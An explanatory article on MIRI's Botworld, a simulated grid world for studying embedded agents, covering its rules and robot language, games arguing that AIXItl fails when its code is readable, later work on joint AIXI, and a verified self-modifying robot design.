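# Botworld, MIRI's simulated world for embedded agents, and why little was built on it

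## What was Botworld for, and how does it work?

Botworld is a simulated world in which robots move about a grid, pick things up, and inspect, dismantle and build other robots. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote it in the programming language Haskell for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was then working on the mathematical theory of safe advanced AI. MIRI (2014) released it on 10 April 2014 with a technical report, *Botworld 1.0*, which is also a runnable Haskell file.

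Botworld is formally a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update together in discrete steps, each according to its own contents and those of its neighbours. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, a cell is either on or off, but a Botworld cell can hold whole computers. The robots' programs are part of the world's contents, so events in the world can affect them, a possibility that the standard mathematical model of an ideal agent leaves out.

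### The agent outside its world

That model is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI is not told which environment it faces, so it considers every program that could be generating its inputs, giving more weight to shorter ones. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), a program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI discards programs that predict wrongly and takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the rest.

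No computer can run AIXI, because it is uncomputable. Hutter therefore defined AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t time steps per cycle. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. AIXItl keeps only the programs that it has proved never overestimate the reward, and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. AIXItl is computable but still hopeless in practice, because its computing time grows as t·2ˡ, and 2ˡ exceeds 10³⁰ even for programs of 100 bits.

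Both models assume a Cartesian boundary, named after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. The agent sits outside its environment and interacts with it only through input and output channels. In Hutter's definition, agent and environment are two Turing machines (idealised computers) that pass symbols to each other but otherwise have "mutually inaccessible work tapes". *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison of the agent to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

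A real computer is not protected from its environment. Heat can flip bits in its memory, and anyone with access can copy or replace its program. Hutter pointed out in 2003 that a robot may work perfectly until its battery dies, which leaves it no time to learn about batteries, and he concluded that such robots need some built-in survival skills. But in his formalism, a dead battery appears only as a run of zero rewards, and the environment still cannot change the agent's work tape.

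The Botworld report illustrates the problem with an agent that looks for a program that would provably earn a good reward, then does whatever that program would do. If only actions matter, the agent earns as much as the program would have. But suppose a machine reads the agent's code and gives a reward only if the code is the program "do nothing ever". The agent would get no reward even if it never acted, because it is running a different program. In 2014 MIRI called agents in this position "naturalistic"; the usual term now is embedded agents, meaning agents whose computation is part of the environment they act on.

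### What MIRI wanted from a toy world

Soares and Fallenstein built Botworld in the weeks before Soares joined MIRI full time on 1 April 2014. Theorists had already proposed several models of agents without a Cartesian boundary. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had proposed one in which the universe computes the agent along with everything else, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied "tiling" agents, which construct successors of the same kind as themselves. These models were abstract and looked very different from AIXI. It was hard to say what any of them would do in a particular case.

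Botworld's first purpose was to provide particular cases. A Botworld game consists of a starting grid, a number of steps and a rule for valuing items, which together fully specify a decision problem. A game can be as simple as packing the most valuable load, but some are strange. In one, a robot hands over a valuable item only if it has simulated your robot and concluded that yours will give it something less valuable in return.

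The second purpose was to test proposed agent designs on such games and find out where they fail. In *Exploring Botworld*, a follow-up post, Soares described the process as trying different formalisms on different edge cases and, when a formalism failed, looking for the smallest game that still showed the failure. He expected most of this work to involve complex agents playing simple games. Nobody was going to run an AIXItl inside a robot, so the world only had to be definite enough for people to work out what an AIXItl would do there.

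Botworld's third purpose was to help MIRI's researchers explain obstacles of self-reference to outsiders. They had found this hard to do in the abstract, and hoped that a game anyone could download would make it easier.

### The grid, the robots and the score

The day after the release, Soares (2014) posted *Illiterate Botworld*, a copy of the source code without the explanatory text. The rules below follow that code.

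The grid is a rectangle that wraps around, so a robot that leaves by the top edge comes back at the bottom. Each cell is either a wall or a square, and a square can hold any number of robots and items. A robot has a frame, a processor, some memory registers and an inventory. The frame sets the robot's colour and strength, and strength limits the total weight the robot can carry. Shields, processors and registers weigh 1 each, a frame weighs 100, and the game's designer sets the weight of cargo. Frames, processors and registers can also exist as loose items, which makes construction possible.

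In each step a robot can give one of seven commands.

| Command | What it does | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Takes the robot to one of the eight neighbouring squares | A wall |
| Lift | Picks up an item from the floor of the square | Too much weight, or another robot using the same item |
| Drop | Puts down an item from the inventory | Naming an item the robot does not have |
| Inspect | Reads a robot's processor and entire memory | The target's shields, or its departure |
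| Destroy | Breaks a robot into its parts | The target's shields, or its departure |
| Build | Assembles a robot from parts on the floor and loads its memory | A wrong set of parts, or another robot using one of them |
| Pass | Nothing | Nothing |

A valid set of parts for Build is exactly one frame, exactly one processor and any number of registers.

Each player has a home square. A player's score is the total value of the items in the inventories of all robots on that square when the game ends, regardless of who programmed the robots. Items on the floor do not count. Scoring depends on the square rather than on a particular robot because robots are temporary. A player usually starts by programming one robot, but a clever program may soon be running on many, and the original may be in pieces.

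The rule is enough to create a Prisoner's Dilemma without special moves for cooperating or defecting, as in an example Soares added in version 1.1. Two robots stand on their players' home squares, each with an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other. The game lasts one step, in which each robot either cooperates by walking to the other square or defects by staying. If both walk, each player gets $2. If both stay, each gets $1. If only one walks, its player gets nothing and the other gets $3.

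### What happens in one step

Botworld measures time in steps and ticks. A step is one update of the whole grid, and a tick is one instruction run inside a robot during a step. For each square, a step goes as follows.

1. **Read the output registers.** Register 2 of each robot holds its command. The update rule reads it and empties it. If the contents do not decode to a command, the robot does nothing, and to other robots this looks the same as a Pass.
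2. **Resolve conflicts.** All commands take effect simultaneously. If two robots try to lift the same item, neither gets it. Inspect and Destroy both count as attacks, and a robot's shields either stop every attack in that step or none: they hold if there are at least as many shields as attacks. Each attack also uses up a shield if there is one. A robot that moves to another square in the same step escapes with its shields intact.
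3. **Update the items and the robots.** Lifted items leave the floor, as do parts that went into a new robot. Dropped items land there, and so does everything left of a destroyed robot. Robots arriving from neighbouring squares join the list, followed by newly built ones.
4. **Write the input registers.** Register 1 of each robot receives a description of the square: which robots are present, with their frames and inventories, what each of them did, and what happened to the items. It does not include anybody's program. Only a robot whose Inspect succeeded also gets the target's processor and memory.
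5. **Run the machines.** Every robot that is still in the square runs its program, newcomers included, and should leave its next command in register 2.

Commands take effect at the same time, so two unshielded robots that attack each other destroy each other. A robot that inspects another receives the target's memory as it was before the target's machine ran in that step, so the target may have rewritten itself by the time the inspector can act on what it read.

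### Inside a robot

The machine inside each robot is a register machine, a very simple computer made up of a numbered list of memory registers. Register 0 holds the program, register 1 the input and register 2 the output; the rest are free for storage. Every register contains a binary tree, which is either empty (Nil) or a joint with two smaller trees attached (Cons). Botworld encodes numbers, commands and programs as these trees. For instance, the command to move north is a joint with two empty trees attached, which is the smallest tree that is not empty.

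Soares and Fallenstein named this language constree. It has four instructions:

- *Nilify* empties a register.
- *Construct* joins the trees in two registers and stores the result in a third.
- *Deconstruct* splits a tree and stores the two halves in two registers.
- *CopyIfNil* copies one register into another, provided that a third register is empty.

At each tick, the machine removes the first instruction from the list in register 0 and carries it out, so a constree program is used up as it runs. Once register 0 is empty, the robot stops for good, because no instruction is left to refill it. To keep running, a program has to copy new instructions into register 0 before the list runs out.

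For example, a program with two instructions can make a robot walk north forever. Register 0 holds the program, register 4 holds a spare copy, and register 3 is empty. The first instruction joins register 3 to itself and stores the result in register 2, which makes the command "move north". The second copies register 4 into register 0 if register 3 is empty, which it always is. This restores the program to its starting state.

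The speed of the processor sets how many ticks the robot gets per step, and a program that has not finished carries on in the next step. At speed 2 the walker runs both instructions and moves in every step. At speed 1 it needs two steps to run them, so it moves in every other step. A faster processor does no harm, because the walker just writes the same command again. Spare ticks can cause problems for programs that issue different commands in sequence. In *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, Soares describes the standard trick, a "wait loop" that idles until register 2 is empty, which signals that a new step has begun.

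Self-modification is therefore an ordinary operation in Botworld. A robot loops by copying its old program back into register 0, and it becomes a different agent if it uses the same instruction to copy in something else. That instruction, CopyIfNil, is also the only conditional one, so a robot makes choices by overwriting its program, or not, depending on what is in another register. The outcome of the Precommitment game, which MIRI later used against AIXI, depends on whether an agent can arrange its own registers in this way.

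If an instruction is unreadable, names a register that does not exist, tries to split an empty tree or produces a tree too large for its register, the machine stops and every register goes blank. With no program left, the robot stays inert until somebody takes it apart.

A robot can reprogram another robot only by destroying and rebuilding it, because Inspect only copies another robot's memory and no command writes to it. Destroying a robot leaves its frame, processor and blank registers in the square. In the next step, the attacker can issue a Build command that names those parts and supplies the new contents of memory. The new robot has the old one's strength, speed and register sizes, but not its program. The whole Build command, including the new program, has to fit in the builder's output register. Any other robot in the square can also interfere with the parts during the step before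 they are rebuilt.

### The stag and its shield

In the Stag Hunt, a standard problem in game theory, two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each has to judge whether to count on the other. Soares's Botworld version has two players, two hares and a stag, all of them robots. Each hare carries one item of low value and has no shield, while the stag carries two valuable items and has one shield. Each player has just enough time to attack one animal, take an item and get home.

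If one hunter attacks the stag alone, the stag's only shield blocks the attack. Blocking uses up the shield, so a second attack in the next step would succeed, but the game is too short for that and the hunter gets nothing.

If both hunters attack in the same step, the stag's one shield stops neither attack and is used up. The stag falls apart into its frame, its processor and its registers, which are now blank, and the two valuable items land on the floor beside them. Each hunter can then lift one item and leave.

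Two details of the code make the hunt slightly more complex than the textbook version. Inspections count as attacks, so the hunters could also destroy the stag if one used Inspect and the other used Destroy. They then have to coordinate again when they collect the spoils, because if both reach for the same item, neither gets it, and they have no step left to try again.

### A boundary that can break

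Botworld still has a Cartesian boundary, and Soares and Fallenstein did not claim to have removed it. A robot's program runs in its registers by its own rules, takes input from register 1 and puts output in register 2, much as Hutter's agent does. The point for them was that this boundary can be broken, since other robots can read the registers or destroy the robot.

They also conceded that robot parts are fundamental objects in Botworld. A processor there is not made of anything smaller, whereas a real one is made of the same matter as everything around it. They tried to keep the rules simple enough that someone could in principle build Botworld inside a lower-level system such as the Game of Life, where a robot would be a pattern of cells. They hoped that conclusions about agents would carry over to such a version, and left this as a possible direction for later releases.

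Orseau and Ring's most extreme proposal draws no boundary around the agent, which is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Botworld's ready-made robots are less realistic but much easier to reason about, a trade-off its designers intended.

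The trade leaves out some of the cases that motivated the project. A real computer always affects its surroundings, if only by giving off heat, and an embedded agent would have to make sure that such side effects do not matter to its goals. Soares and Fallenstein set that problem aside and kept the more tractable one, that somebody may read the agent's code. Botworld also leaves out partial damage. The report's opening example of a broken boundary is heat causing errors in an agent's memory, but nothing in the code of version 1.0 can do that to a robot. Other robots can read or destroy all of its memory, but they cannot change a single register and leave the rest running.

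## What did the Botworld games show about AIXI?

The Botworld report only sketched an agent that misses a reward reserved for the program "do nothing ever". A reader of the announcement asked to see the mathematics, and Soares replied by turning the sketch into a Botworld game. Your robot starts on your home square. A robot on the next square holds a valuable item, and it will carry the item to your home square only if it inspects a visitor and finds exactly the smallest program that never acts. The winning plan is to move right and then rewrite yourself into that program. Soares argued that AIXI would find this plan but carry out only the visible part, moving right and standing still without rewriting its program.

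Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that AIXI learns, so after standing still failed to bring the other robot over, it would discard every hypothesis that had predicted success. Another doubted that AIXI would consider the plan, because none of its outputs would rewrite its program. Soares said he had been assuming an AIXI with plenty of practice at the game. He gave a fuller argument later in 2014 in *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, using a game that allows for practice.

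### The Precommitment game

The game has two squares and lasts five steps. The player's robot, Rob, starts on the left square, the player's home, with cargo worth $1. A robot called Omega starts on the right square with cargo worth $100. Rob can read Omega's program, but Omega has too many shields for Rob to destroy it in the time available. Rob can stay at home and score $1, or trade cargoes with Omega and score $100.

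Omega drops its cargo in the third step, but only if it has established that Rob will drop the $1 cargo in the same step. Rob's machine may be far too large for Omega to simulate. Omega therefore inspects Rob's memory and compares the first eight registers with a template. Registers 0, 1 and 2 do their usual jobs, and the other five must look like this:

| Register | Required contents |
|---|---|
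| 3 | Nothing |
| 4 | The command to drop the cargo |
| 5 | A wait loop, followed by a jump to register 6 |
| 6 | A program that copies register 4 into the output register, then jumps to register 7 |
| 7 | A wait loop, followed by any code at all |

A robot in this state is easy to predict. It idles until the next step begins, issues the drop command, and idles until the command has gone through before it can do anything else. Omega ignores the remaining registers, so they can hold a program of any size. The template excludes many robots that would have kept the bargain. Soares accepted this because the template is meant to exclude every robot that would break it.

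To win, Rob has to move right in the first step and have its registers in the required form by the inspection. It then drops its own cargo in the third step, lifts Omega's in the fourth and returns home in the fifth.

Soares ran this game with a small robot he programmed by hand. The winning program came with version 1.1 of Botworld, and *Exploring Botworld* pointed to the file as a spoiler for readers who wanted to write their own. The accompanying script plays the robot against Omega twice in a row. Soares called the program a hard-coded strategy and hardly a rational agent. Nobody ran AIXItl, so the claim that it would lose rests entirely on reasoning from its definition.

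### Why AIXItl would lose

Soares asked readers to imagine an enormous AIXItl, written in constree and loaded into Rob, with registers 1 and 2 as its channels. The game repeats indefinitely, and Rob's memory carries over between rounds, so AIXItl has all the time it needs to learn the rules. If Rob ends a round on the home square, the reward is the value of everything that robots on that square are holding. Otherwise it is zero.

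At each step, AIXItl chooses only what to put in register 2. The rest of the memory holds whatever the calculation needs, so AIXItl cannot choose to put a wait loop in register 5. Omega therefore refuses the trade in every round. More computing time or a higher limit on program length makes no difference, and Soares argued that the full, uncomputable AIXI would fail in the same way.

The template also conflicts with AIXItl's design. A robot that passes inspection has already fixed its next command, but AIXItl runs a new search before every command. To pass, it would have to stop being AIXItl for a while and then start again, which is why Soares described the game as one that requires self-modification. He concluded that AIXItl does not control one of its outputs, its own program, and does badly whenever that output matters.

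Since few real situations involve a trading partner with a template, Soares added a second case, the HeatingUp game. It is not a Botworld game, because Botworld has no heat. Rob can cooperate or exploit, and Omega can cooperate or defect, with these payoffs:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rob cooperates** | 2 each | 1 each |
| **Rob exploits** | Rob 3, Omega 0 | 1 each |

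Rob can exploit Omega only after a heavy computation, which warms up Rob's hardware. Omega doesn't need to read Rob's code, because it can measure the temperature, and it defects if and only if Rob heats up. A sensible Rob would skip the computation, cooperate and get 2. AIXItl works through a vast number of programs before every action, so it always heats up and gets 1.

One reader suggested that Rob could make the thermometer useless by always running hot while usually cooperating. This works if Omega is free to respond. When Rob cooperates with probability p, Omega earns 2p on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should cooperate whenever p is above one half. Rob then earns 3 − p on average, which is more than the 2 it would get by staying cool. Soares replied that his Omega has visibly committed itself to punishing heat, and the trick fails against that Omega. The game therefore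 depends on an opponent that doesn't adapt, much as the Precommitment game does.

### A rigged game?

Soares acknowledged that it is always possible to design a game that one particular agent will lose, but argued that his game was not of that kind. Omega's test does not mention AIXItl. Any robot that can arrange its registers may pass, and an intelligent robot that can read Omega's program ought to be able to work out what the test requires. The "do nothing ever" game is easier to dismiss as rigged, because it rewards only one exact program, which is useless for anything else.

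The complaint also overlooks the claim Soares was trying to refute. Hutter had described AIXItl as superior to any other agent with the same limits on time and length, and one fair counterexample is enough to show that this does not hold for agents inside their environment. The game does not contradict Hutter's theorem, which assumes the separation between agent and environment that the game removes. The theorem is also narrower than Soares's wording implied. As a reader noted, it guarantees only that AIXItl will match programs whose good performance has a formal proof.

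Another objection was that AIXItl could easily win from outside Botworld by designing the program that Rob runs. Soares agreed, and said this was his point. AIXItl is clever enough to win the game, but nobody in the real world will get to run an agent from outside the universe.

He gave a similar answer to those who would keep AIXI only as a standard for measuring intelligence. Hutter and Shane Legg had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its rewards across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI gets the top score by definition. But the measure assumes that an agent affects its environment only through its outputs, so it leaves out any effects of the agent's heat or legible code. An agent with a high score might happen to play HeatingUp well, but the score is no reason to expect it.

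### The wiring

The most damaging criticism concerned how Soares had connected AIXItl to the robot. Such a robot needs a calculation that produces AIXItl's outputs and a router that turns them into something the robot does. Soares's router writes only to register 2. A router that could not issue the command "move right" would also lose the game, and nobody would attribute that loss to AIXItl. The critic proposed a router that can write to every register, which would let the robot satisfy Omega while still using AIXItl for its calculation.

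Soares replied that the robot would be AIXItl only until its first output. After that it runs whatever program it has just written, and Hutter's proofs no longer apply, because they assume that the agent will remain AIXItl. The new program might not even have a model of its environment. The critic did not expect much from such a robot either, and thought it would probably destroy itself while experimenting. But he wanted an argument about what AIXItl is intelligent enough to choose, whereas the Precommitment game only concerns what Soares's robot is physically able to do.

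That criticism is correct. With Soares's router, AIXItl has no decision to make, so the game cannot show anything about its judgement. The game shows only that the definition of AIXItl does not specify how to connect it to a body, and that a robot using either of these routers does not inherit AIXItl's guarantees.

A third arrangement came from a reader who wanted to give AIXItl control over its registers without letting it erase itself. The robot would go through a cycle:

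1. Pass the current state of the machine to a "virtual" AIXItl as its observation.
2. Take AIXItl's output, which is a new program for the robot.
3. Save a backup of the machine, with AIXItl in it.
4. Run the new program, which ends by restoring the backup.

As precautions, the reader specified that AIXItl would write its programs in a restricted language in which every program eventually halts, and that these programs would have no access to the backup. AIXItl would treat this setup as an ordinary environment. It receives a description of a robot, sends back a new configuration, and later receives another description. It does not recognize that the robot it keeps reprogramming is also the one running it.

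This robot could pass Omega's test. AIXItl can output a program that fills registers 3 to 7 as required, and the backup can sit in a later register, where Omega does not look. Since the game repeats, AIXItl could learn by trial and error that this is rewarded. The scheme might even work for HeatingUp, because AIXItl exists only as a stored backup while its program is running. If it thinks before Omega takes the temperature, the robot can stay cool for the whole game.

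Botworld makes the scheme harder to carry out because an invalid instruction blanks every register, including the one with the backup. The restricted language would have to rule out such errors as well as endless loops. The reader also conceded that this AIXItl would not understand that it could die, and that a stricter Omega could require the backup register to be empty.

Even so, the proposal undermines Soares's statement that no AIXItl can win, unless "AIXItl" means only the version he set up. He had already written that a variant with access to its own registers might learn the game, though he did not know how to build one. In the discussion he added that somebody could probably make such a variant useful, but he thought this was a backwards way to study self-modification when researchers could start from models designed for the purpose.

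### Learning that one can be replaced

A longer argument concerned whether AIXI could learn that it is part of the world. Its defenders noted that AIXI considers every computable environment, including those that at some moment start ignoring AIXI's outputs and obey some other program instead. This fairly describes what happens to a robot that rewrites itself. If AIXI came to believe such a hypothesis, it would have a reason to influence its successor while it still could.

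Opponents answered by pointing to the equation AIXI uses to choose an action. In the form that Wyeth and Hutter use for a general environment, with AIXI's own mixture put in, the first action is:

argmax(a₁) Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [r₁ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Here a₁ to aₘ are the actions, and e₁ to eₘ are the percepts, each of which contains an observation and a reward r. The last term, ξ, is the probability that AIXI's weighted mixture of programs assigns to those percepts if AIXI takes those actions. Each Σ averages over what the environment might do next. Each max represents the assumption that AIXI will then pick the best available action. The equation has no term for the possibility that something in the environment changes how AIXI picks.

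One of the defenders eventually worked this out himself. He imagined a hypothesis containing a perfect simulation of the agent's hardware, including its waste heat, and traced the signals through it. The simulated physics determines what the agent will see, but the agent's next output still comes from the max operation, which is outside the simulation. He conceded the point, though he later wondered whether he had misread Hutter's definition.

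A hypothesis in which the environment switches to a successor only partly solves this problem. The successor has to be computable and AIXI is not, so AIXI can never represent the successor as another AIXI. The hypothesis is also complicated, so it starts with a low weight, and it would need to gain a lot of weight before the first self-modification, when there is no evidence for it yet. Some defenders thought AIXI might manage with help, such as a guardian that protects it until it has learned enough.

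Cole Wyeth later worked out what that help might look like. Hutter had always insisted to him that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head, because people who believe in immaterial souls mostly look after their bodies. Wyeth's version of AIXI works out from its percepts which actions it would have chosen, and ignores the record of what it actually did. If engineers tamper harmlessly with its hardware while it watches its own movements, it will notice that the movements sometimes differ from its choices. It can learn the physics of this interference and infer that an anvil would make the interference permanent. It would then avoid the anvil without representing its choices as products of the hardware.

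So a learner can find out more about its own hardware than it first appears from the equation. But this does not help Soares's Rob, because nothing in the Precommitment game tampers with Rob's registers, so Rob has no interference to observe. Even if Rob understood everything, it could not write to register 5.

### Fatal mistakes

The help is necessary because Hutter's optimality results require environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes, and a robot that modifies itself by writing a broken program into its own memory cannot try again. Every learner faces this problem. One possible world may permanently ruin any agent that presses a button, while another ruins any agent that doesn't, so no agent can do well in both without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

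A critic argued that the robot Soares had shown winning did so because a person who knew the rules wrote its program, not because it had a better theory of itself than AIXItl. A general learner with access to its own registers but no such knowledge, on this view, would very likely wreck itself before it met Omega's conditions, whether or not it believed in a Cartesian boundary.

This point is right about robots that can write to their own registers, and it weakens the contrast Soares drew. The hand-written robot shows that the game can be won, but not that any intelligent agent would learn to win it. But the point does not explain why AIXItl loses in Soares's own set-up, where failure is harmless and his Rob can try again forever but still cannot make the trade.

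Soares said he wanted to show only that AIXI is not the ideal that AI research should approximate, and that it is a poor tool for studying self-modification. Several of his critics already accepted both points. At the end of the discussion, the two sides still disagreed about the stronger claim that AIXI cannot learn certain facts about itself, and neither had a proof.

### Joint AIXI

More than ten years later, there was still no proof. Wyeth and Hutter took up the question because Wyeth could not find a solid formal argument that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. In a May 2025 paper, they examined the most direct way of making AIXI treat itself as part of the world, which most researchers had assumed would not work.

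In ordinary AIXI, each hypothesis is a program that turns the agent's actions into its percepts, and it doesn't have to explain the actions. In "joint AIXI", each hypothesis has to predict the whole history of actions and percepts, as if a single process had produced both. The agent still chooses its actions to maximise reward, but its choices now count as evidence, because an action raises the weight of every hypothesis that predicted it. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as evidence about the world it is in.

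Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them can predict its actions exactly. This makes it hard to prove anything about what it will do, so Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions and joint AIXI only has to predict the percepts.

In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and observes only its reward, which is the same digit. They adapted a 2011 theorem about sequence prediction to prove that, for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match its action. Its shortfalls in confidence add up, so the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls towards zero. Ordinary AIXI always keeps that probability above some fixed positive number. Joint AIXI has trouble because a hypothesis that correctly predicts the copying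 can still lose weight by mispredicting the actions.

Part of the problem was a technicality. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Suppose joint AIXI gives 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.1 to a reward of 0, with the missing 0.3 going to programs that have stopped. Normalisation divides both figures by their sum, 0.7, giving about 0.86 and 0.14. With this correction at every step, joint AIXI's predictions converge on the truth in every deterministic environment that it considers and that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they left the question open.

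They also mention a variant that judges each hypothesis only by how well it predicts percepts, given the actions. This variant predicts at least as well as ordinary AIXI, up to a constant factor, whatever the actions are, so the copying environment does not defeat it.

The negative result is limited because the sequences that fool joint AIXI are uncomputable and chosen to cause trouble. A working joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. MIRI had assumed that joint AIXI would fail, so it developed a different version of AIXI using reflective oracles.

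These theorems are relevant to the 2014 argument about learning because they concern what an agent can learn to predict when its own actions are part of what it has to explain. They do not resolve the Precommitment game, because they are all about predicting percepts and none involves an environment that reads the agent's code. If joint AIXI were running inside Rob and could write only to register 2, Omega would refuse even if joint AIXI predicted the refusal perfectly.

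## What was built on Botworld, and why did the work stop?

The Precommitment game came with version 1.1 of Botworld, which Soares released in 2014 with three other games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Self-destruction. The new version was also easier to use. Users could pause a step after the robots' commands had taken effect but before their machines ran, and see what had happened in each square. They could also write robot programs in ct, a small language that let them name registers instead of numbering them. Soares promised posts explaining the Precommitment game and Self-destruction. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* covered the first, but no post on the second seems to have followed.

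Some readers had bigger plans for Botworld than MIRI did. One suggested that MIRI hold a programming competition with prizes to attract skilled hackers. Botworld reminded others of Core War, an old game in which programs fight in shared memory. In *Exploring Botworld*, Soares answered that people were welcome to write games and robots for fun, but MIRI had no plans to make Botworld more than an explanatory tool. Anyone following MIRI's research needed to know only roughly what the rules were, or just that Botworld existed.

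Another reader asked about pitting robots that followed rival decision theories against each other in partly random scenarios. A commenter doubted that anyone would learn much from this, because nobody knew how to program either theory in general. Somebody might work out what each theory recommends in one game and program two robots to do that, but a game simple enough for this is probably simple enough to solve by hand. The Precommitment game was also simple enough to solve by hand. The robot Soares ran in it was hand-written, and the argument about AIXItl didn't need a robot.

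### A robot that can replace itself

One project tried to put a reasoning agent into Botworld. Ramana Kumar, a PhD student at Cambridge who worked on machine-checked proofs, joined Fallenstein to build a robot that could turn itself into a provably safe robot of the same general design. The Future of Life Institute funded the project with a $36,750 grant titled *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*. In a talk of the same name at Asilomar in January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) gave examples of what "safe" might mean. The robot might have to keep another robot from being destroyed, or guarantee a minimum score that it could raise over time but never lower.

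An improved successor may be smarter than the agent that builds it. If so, the agent can't predict the successor's actions one by one, because an agent that could do so would already be as capable as the successor. It can only reason about those actions abstractly, for instance by proving that whatever the successor does will meet some condition. MIRI called this Vingean reflection and used formal logic as a model of it.

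Kumar and Fallenstein chose a design with two parts. The suggester can be as sophisticated as anyone likes, and nobody has to trust it. The verifier is simple enough to trust completely. In a later talk under the same title, at a theorem-proving conference in Obergurgl, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) gave the procedure as follows:

1. The robot runs its default policy, which produces an action and a policy for the next step.
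2. The suggester receives these, along with the robot's latest observation. It returns an alternative action, an alternative next policy and a theorem.
3. The verifier checks that the theorem has the right form. It must state that the alternative leads to at least as much utility as the default.
4. If the theorem passes, the robot adopts the suggestion. Otherwise it keeps the default.

A bad suggester can therefore waste time, but it can't make the robot do anything worse than the default. Self-modification needs no special treatment, because every move includes choosing the program that will make the next move. AIXItl lacked this control over its own program in the Precommitment game.

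### A world with a hole in it

The theorem in step 3 compares what will happen if the robot takes the suggestion with what will happen if it doesn't. It is not obvious what this comparison means in Botworld, because the robot's program is part of the grid and the rules are deterministic, so a full description of the grid already determines what the robot will do. Asking what would follow from some other action is like asking what would follow if the robot's program were different.

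Kumar and Fallenstein dealt with this by defining a "state with a hole", a description of the grid that leaves out what the robot is about to write. A function takes such a state and a proposed action, and returns the robot's next observation and the new state of the grid. (It can also return nothing, presumably for cases such as the robot's destruction.) If h is the state with a hole, u measures utility, π and a are the default policy and action, and π′ and a′ are the suggested ones, then the theorem has to show that

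u(h(π′, a′)) ≥ u(h(π, a)).

The two sides describe the same world with the same hole filled in two ways.

This works because the designer has told the agent where the hole is. The rest of the grid stays fixed when the contents of the hole change, which is reasonable if the robot's program exists in only one place. But if another robot carries an exact copy of the program and will make the same choice, the definition has the agent compare worlds in which its own action changes and its copy's does not, and one of these worlds is impossible. The hole makes the comparison precise, but it may not always be the right comparison.

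### Why the robot can't trust its successor's proofs

Suppose the suggestion is to install a successor that also has a suggester and a verifier. The robot has to prove that the successor's actions will be safe. It knows that the successor will act only on proofs of safety, so the only step that seems to remain is from "the successor has proved that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".

If the two robots use the same formal system, T, the robot must prove in T, for each statement φ that matters, that if T proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who uses T presumably believes what it proves, but by Löb's theorem, T can prove that implication only when it can already prove φ. If T could prove the implication for every φ, it could prove every statement, including that unsafe actions are safe.

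*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to explain the obstacle. When φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the statement "if T proves φ, then φ" amounts to saying that T does not prove 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

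An agent that trusts its own reasoning too little cannot approve even simple changes to itself, while one that trusts it too much reasons unsoundly about its successors. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent of the second kind that puts off an important task forever. It leaves the task to its successor because it has proved that the successor will make sure it gets done, and each successor does the same.

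### Descending trust and model polymorphism

A stronger system can prove, without contradiction, that whatever a weaker one proves is true. The simplest way round the obstacle, descending trust, uses a sequence of systems in which T₁₀₀ can prove this about T₉₉, T₉₉ can prove it about T₉₈, and so on. A robot that reasons in T₁₀₀ can safely build a successor that reasons in T₉₉. But each generation has a weaker logic than its parent, which is strange for a line of self-improving machines, and the sequence runs out after a hundred generations.

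Model polymorphism removes the countdown. Fallenstein and Kumar explained it with the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If the part that handles replacement never changes, verifying it once is enough. If updates can change that part too, the system has to trust a chain of future versions, each of which approves the next.

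Their solution uses assumptions about very large infinite sets. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. If one exists, it provides room for a complete model of the logic, and a logic that has a model is consistent. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t such cardinals nested one inside another. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The operating system installs v only if it receives a proof of this statement:

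*For every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).*

Fallenstein and Kumar showed that if this statement is provable, then a slightly weaker one is true:

*For every t, if L(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).*

Trusting the proof requires one extra cardinal, but installing v also uses up one update. For the original system to be safe for t + 1 updates, each version it installs only has to be safe for t, which the weaker statement guarantees whenever L(t + 1) holds. So under L(t + 1) the original is safe for t + 1 updates, provided someone has checked its behaviour apart from the replacement mechanism. This is the same kind of guarantee that the original requires of v. The new version can use the same rule for its own successor, and no generation has a weaker logic than the last.

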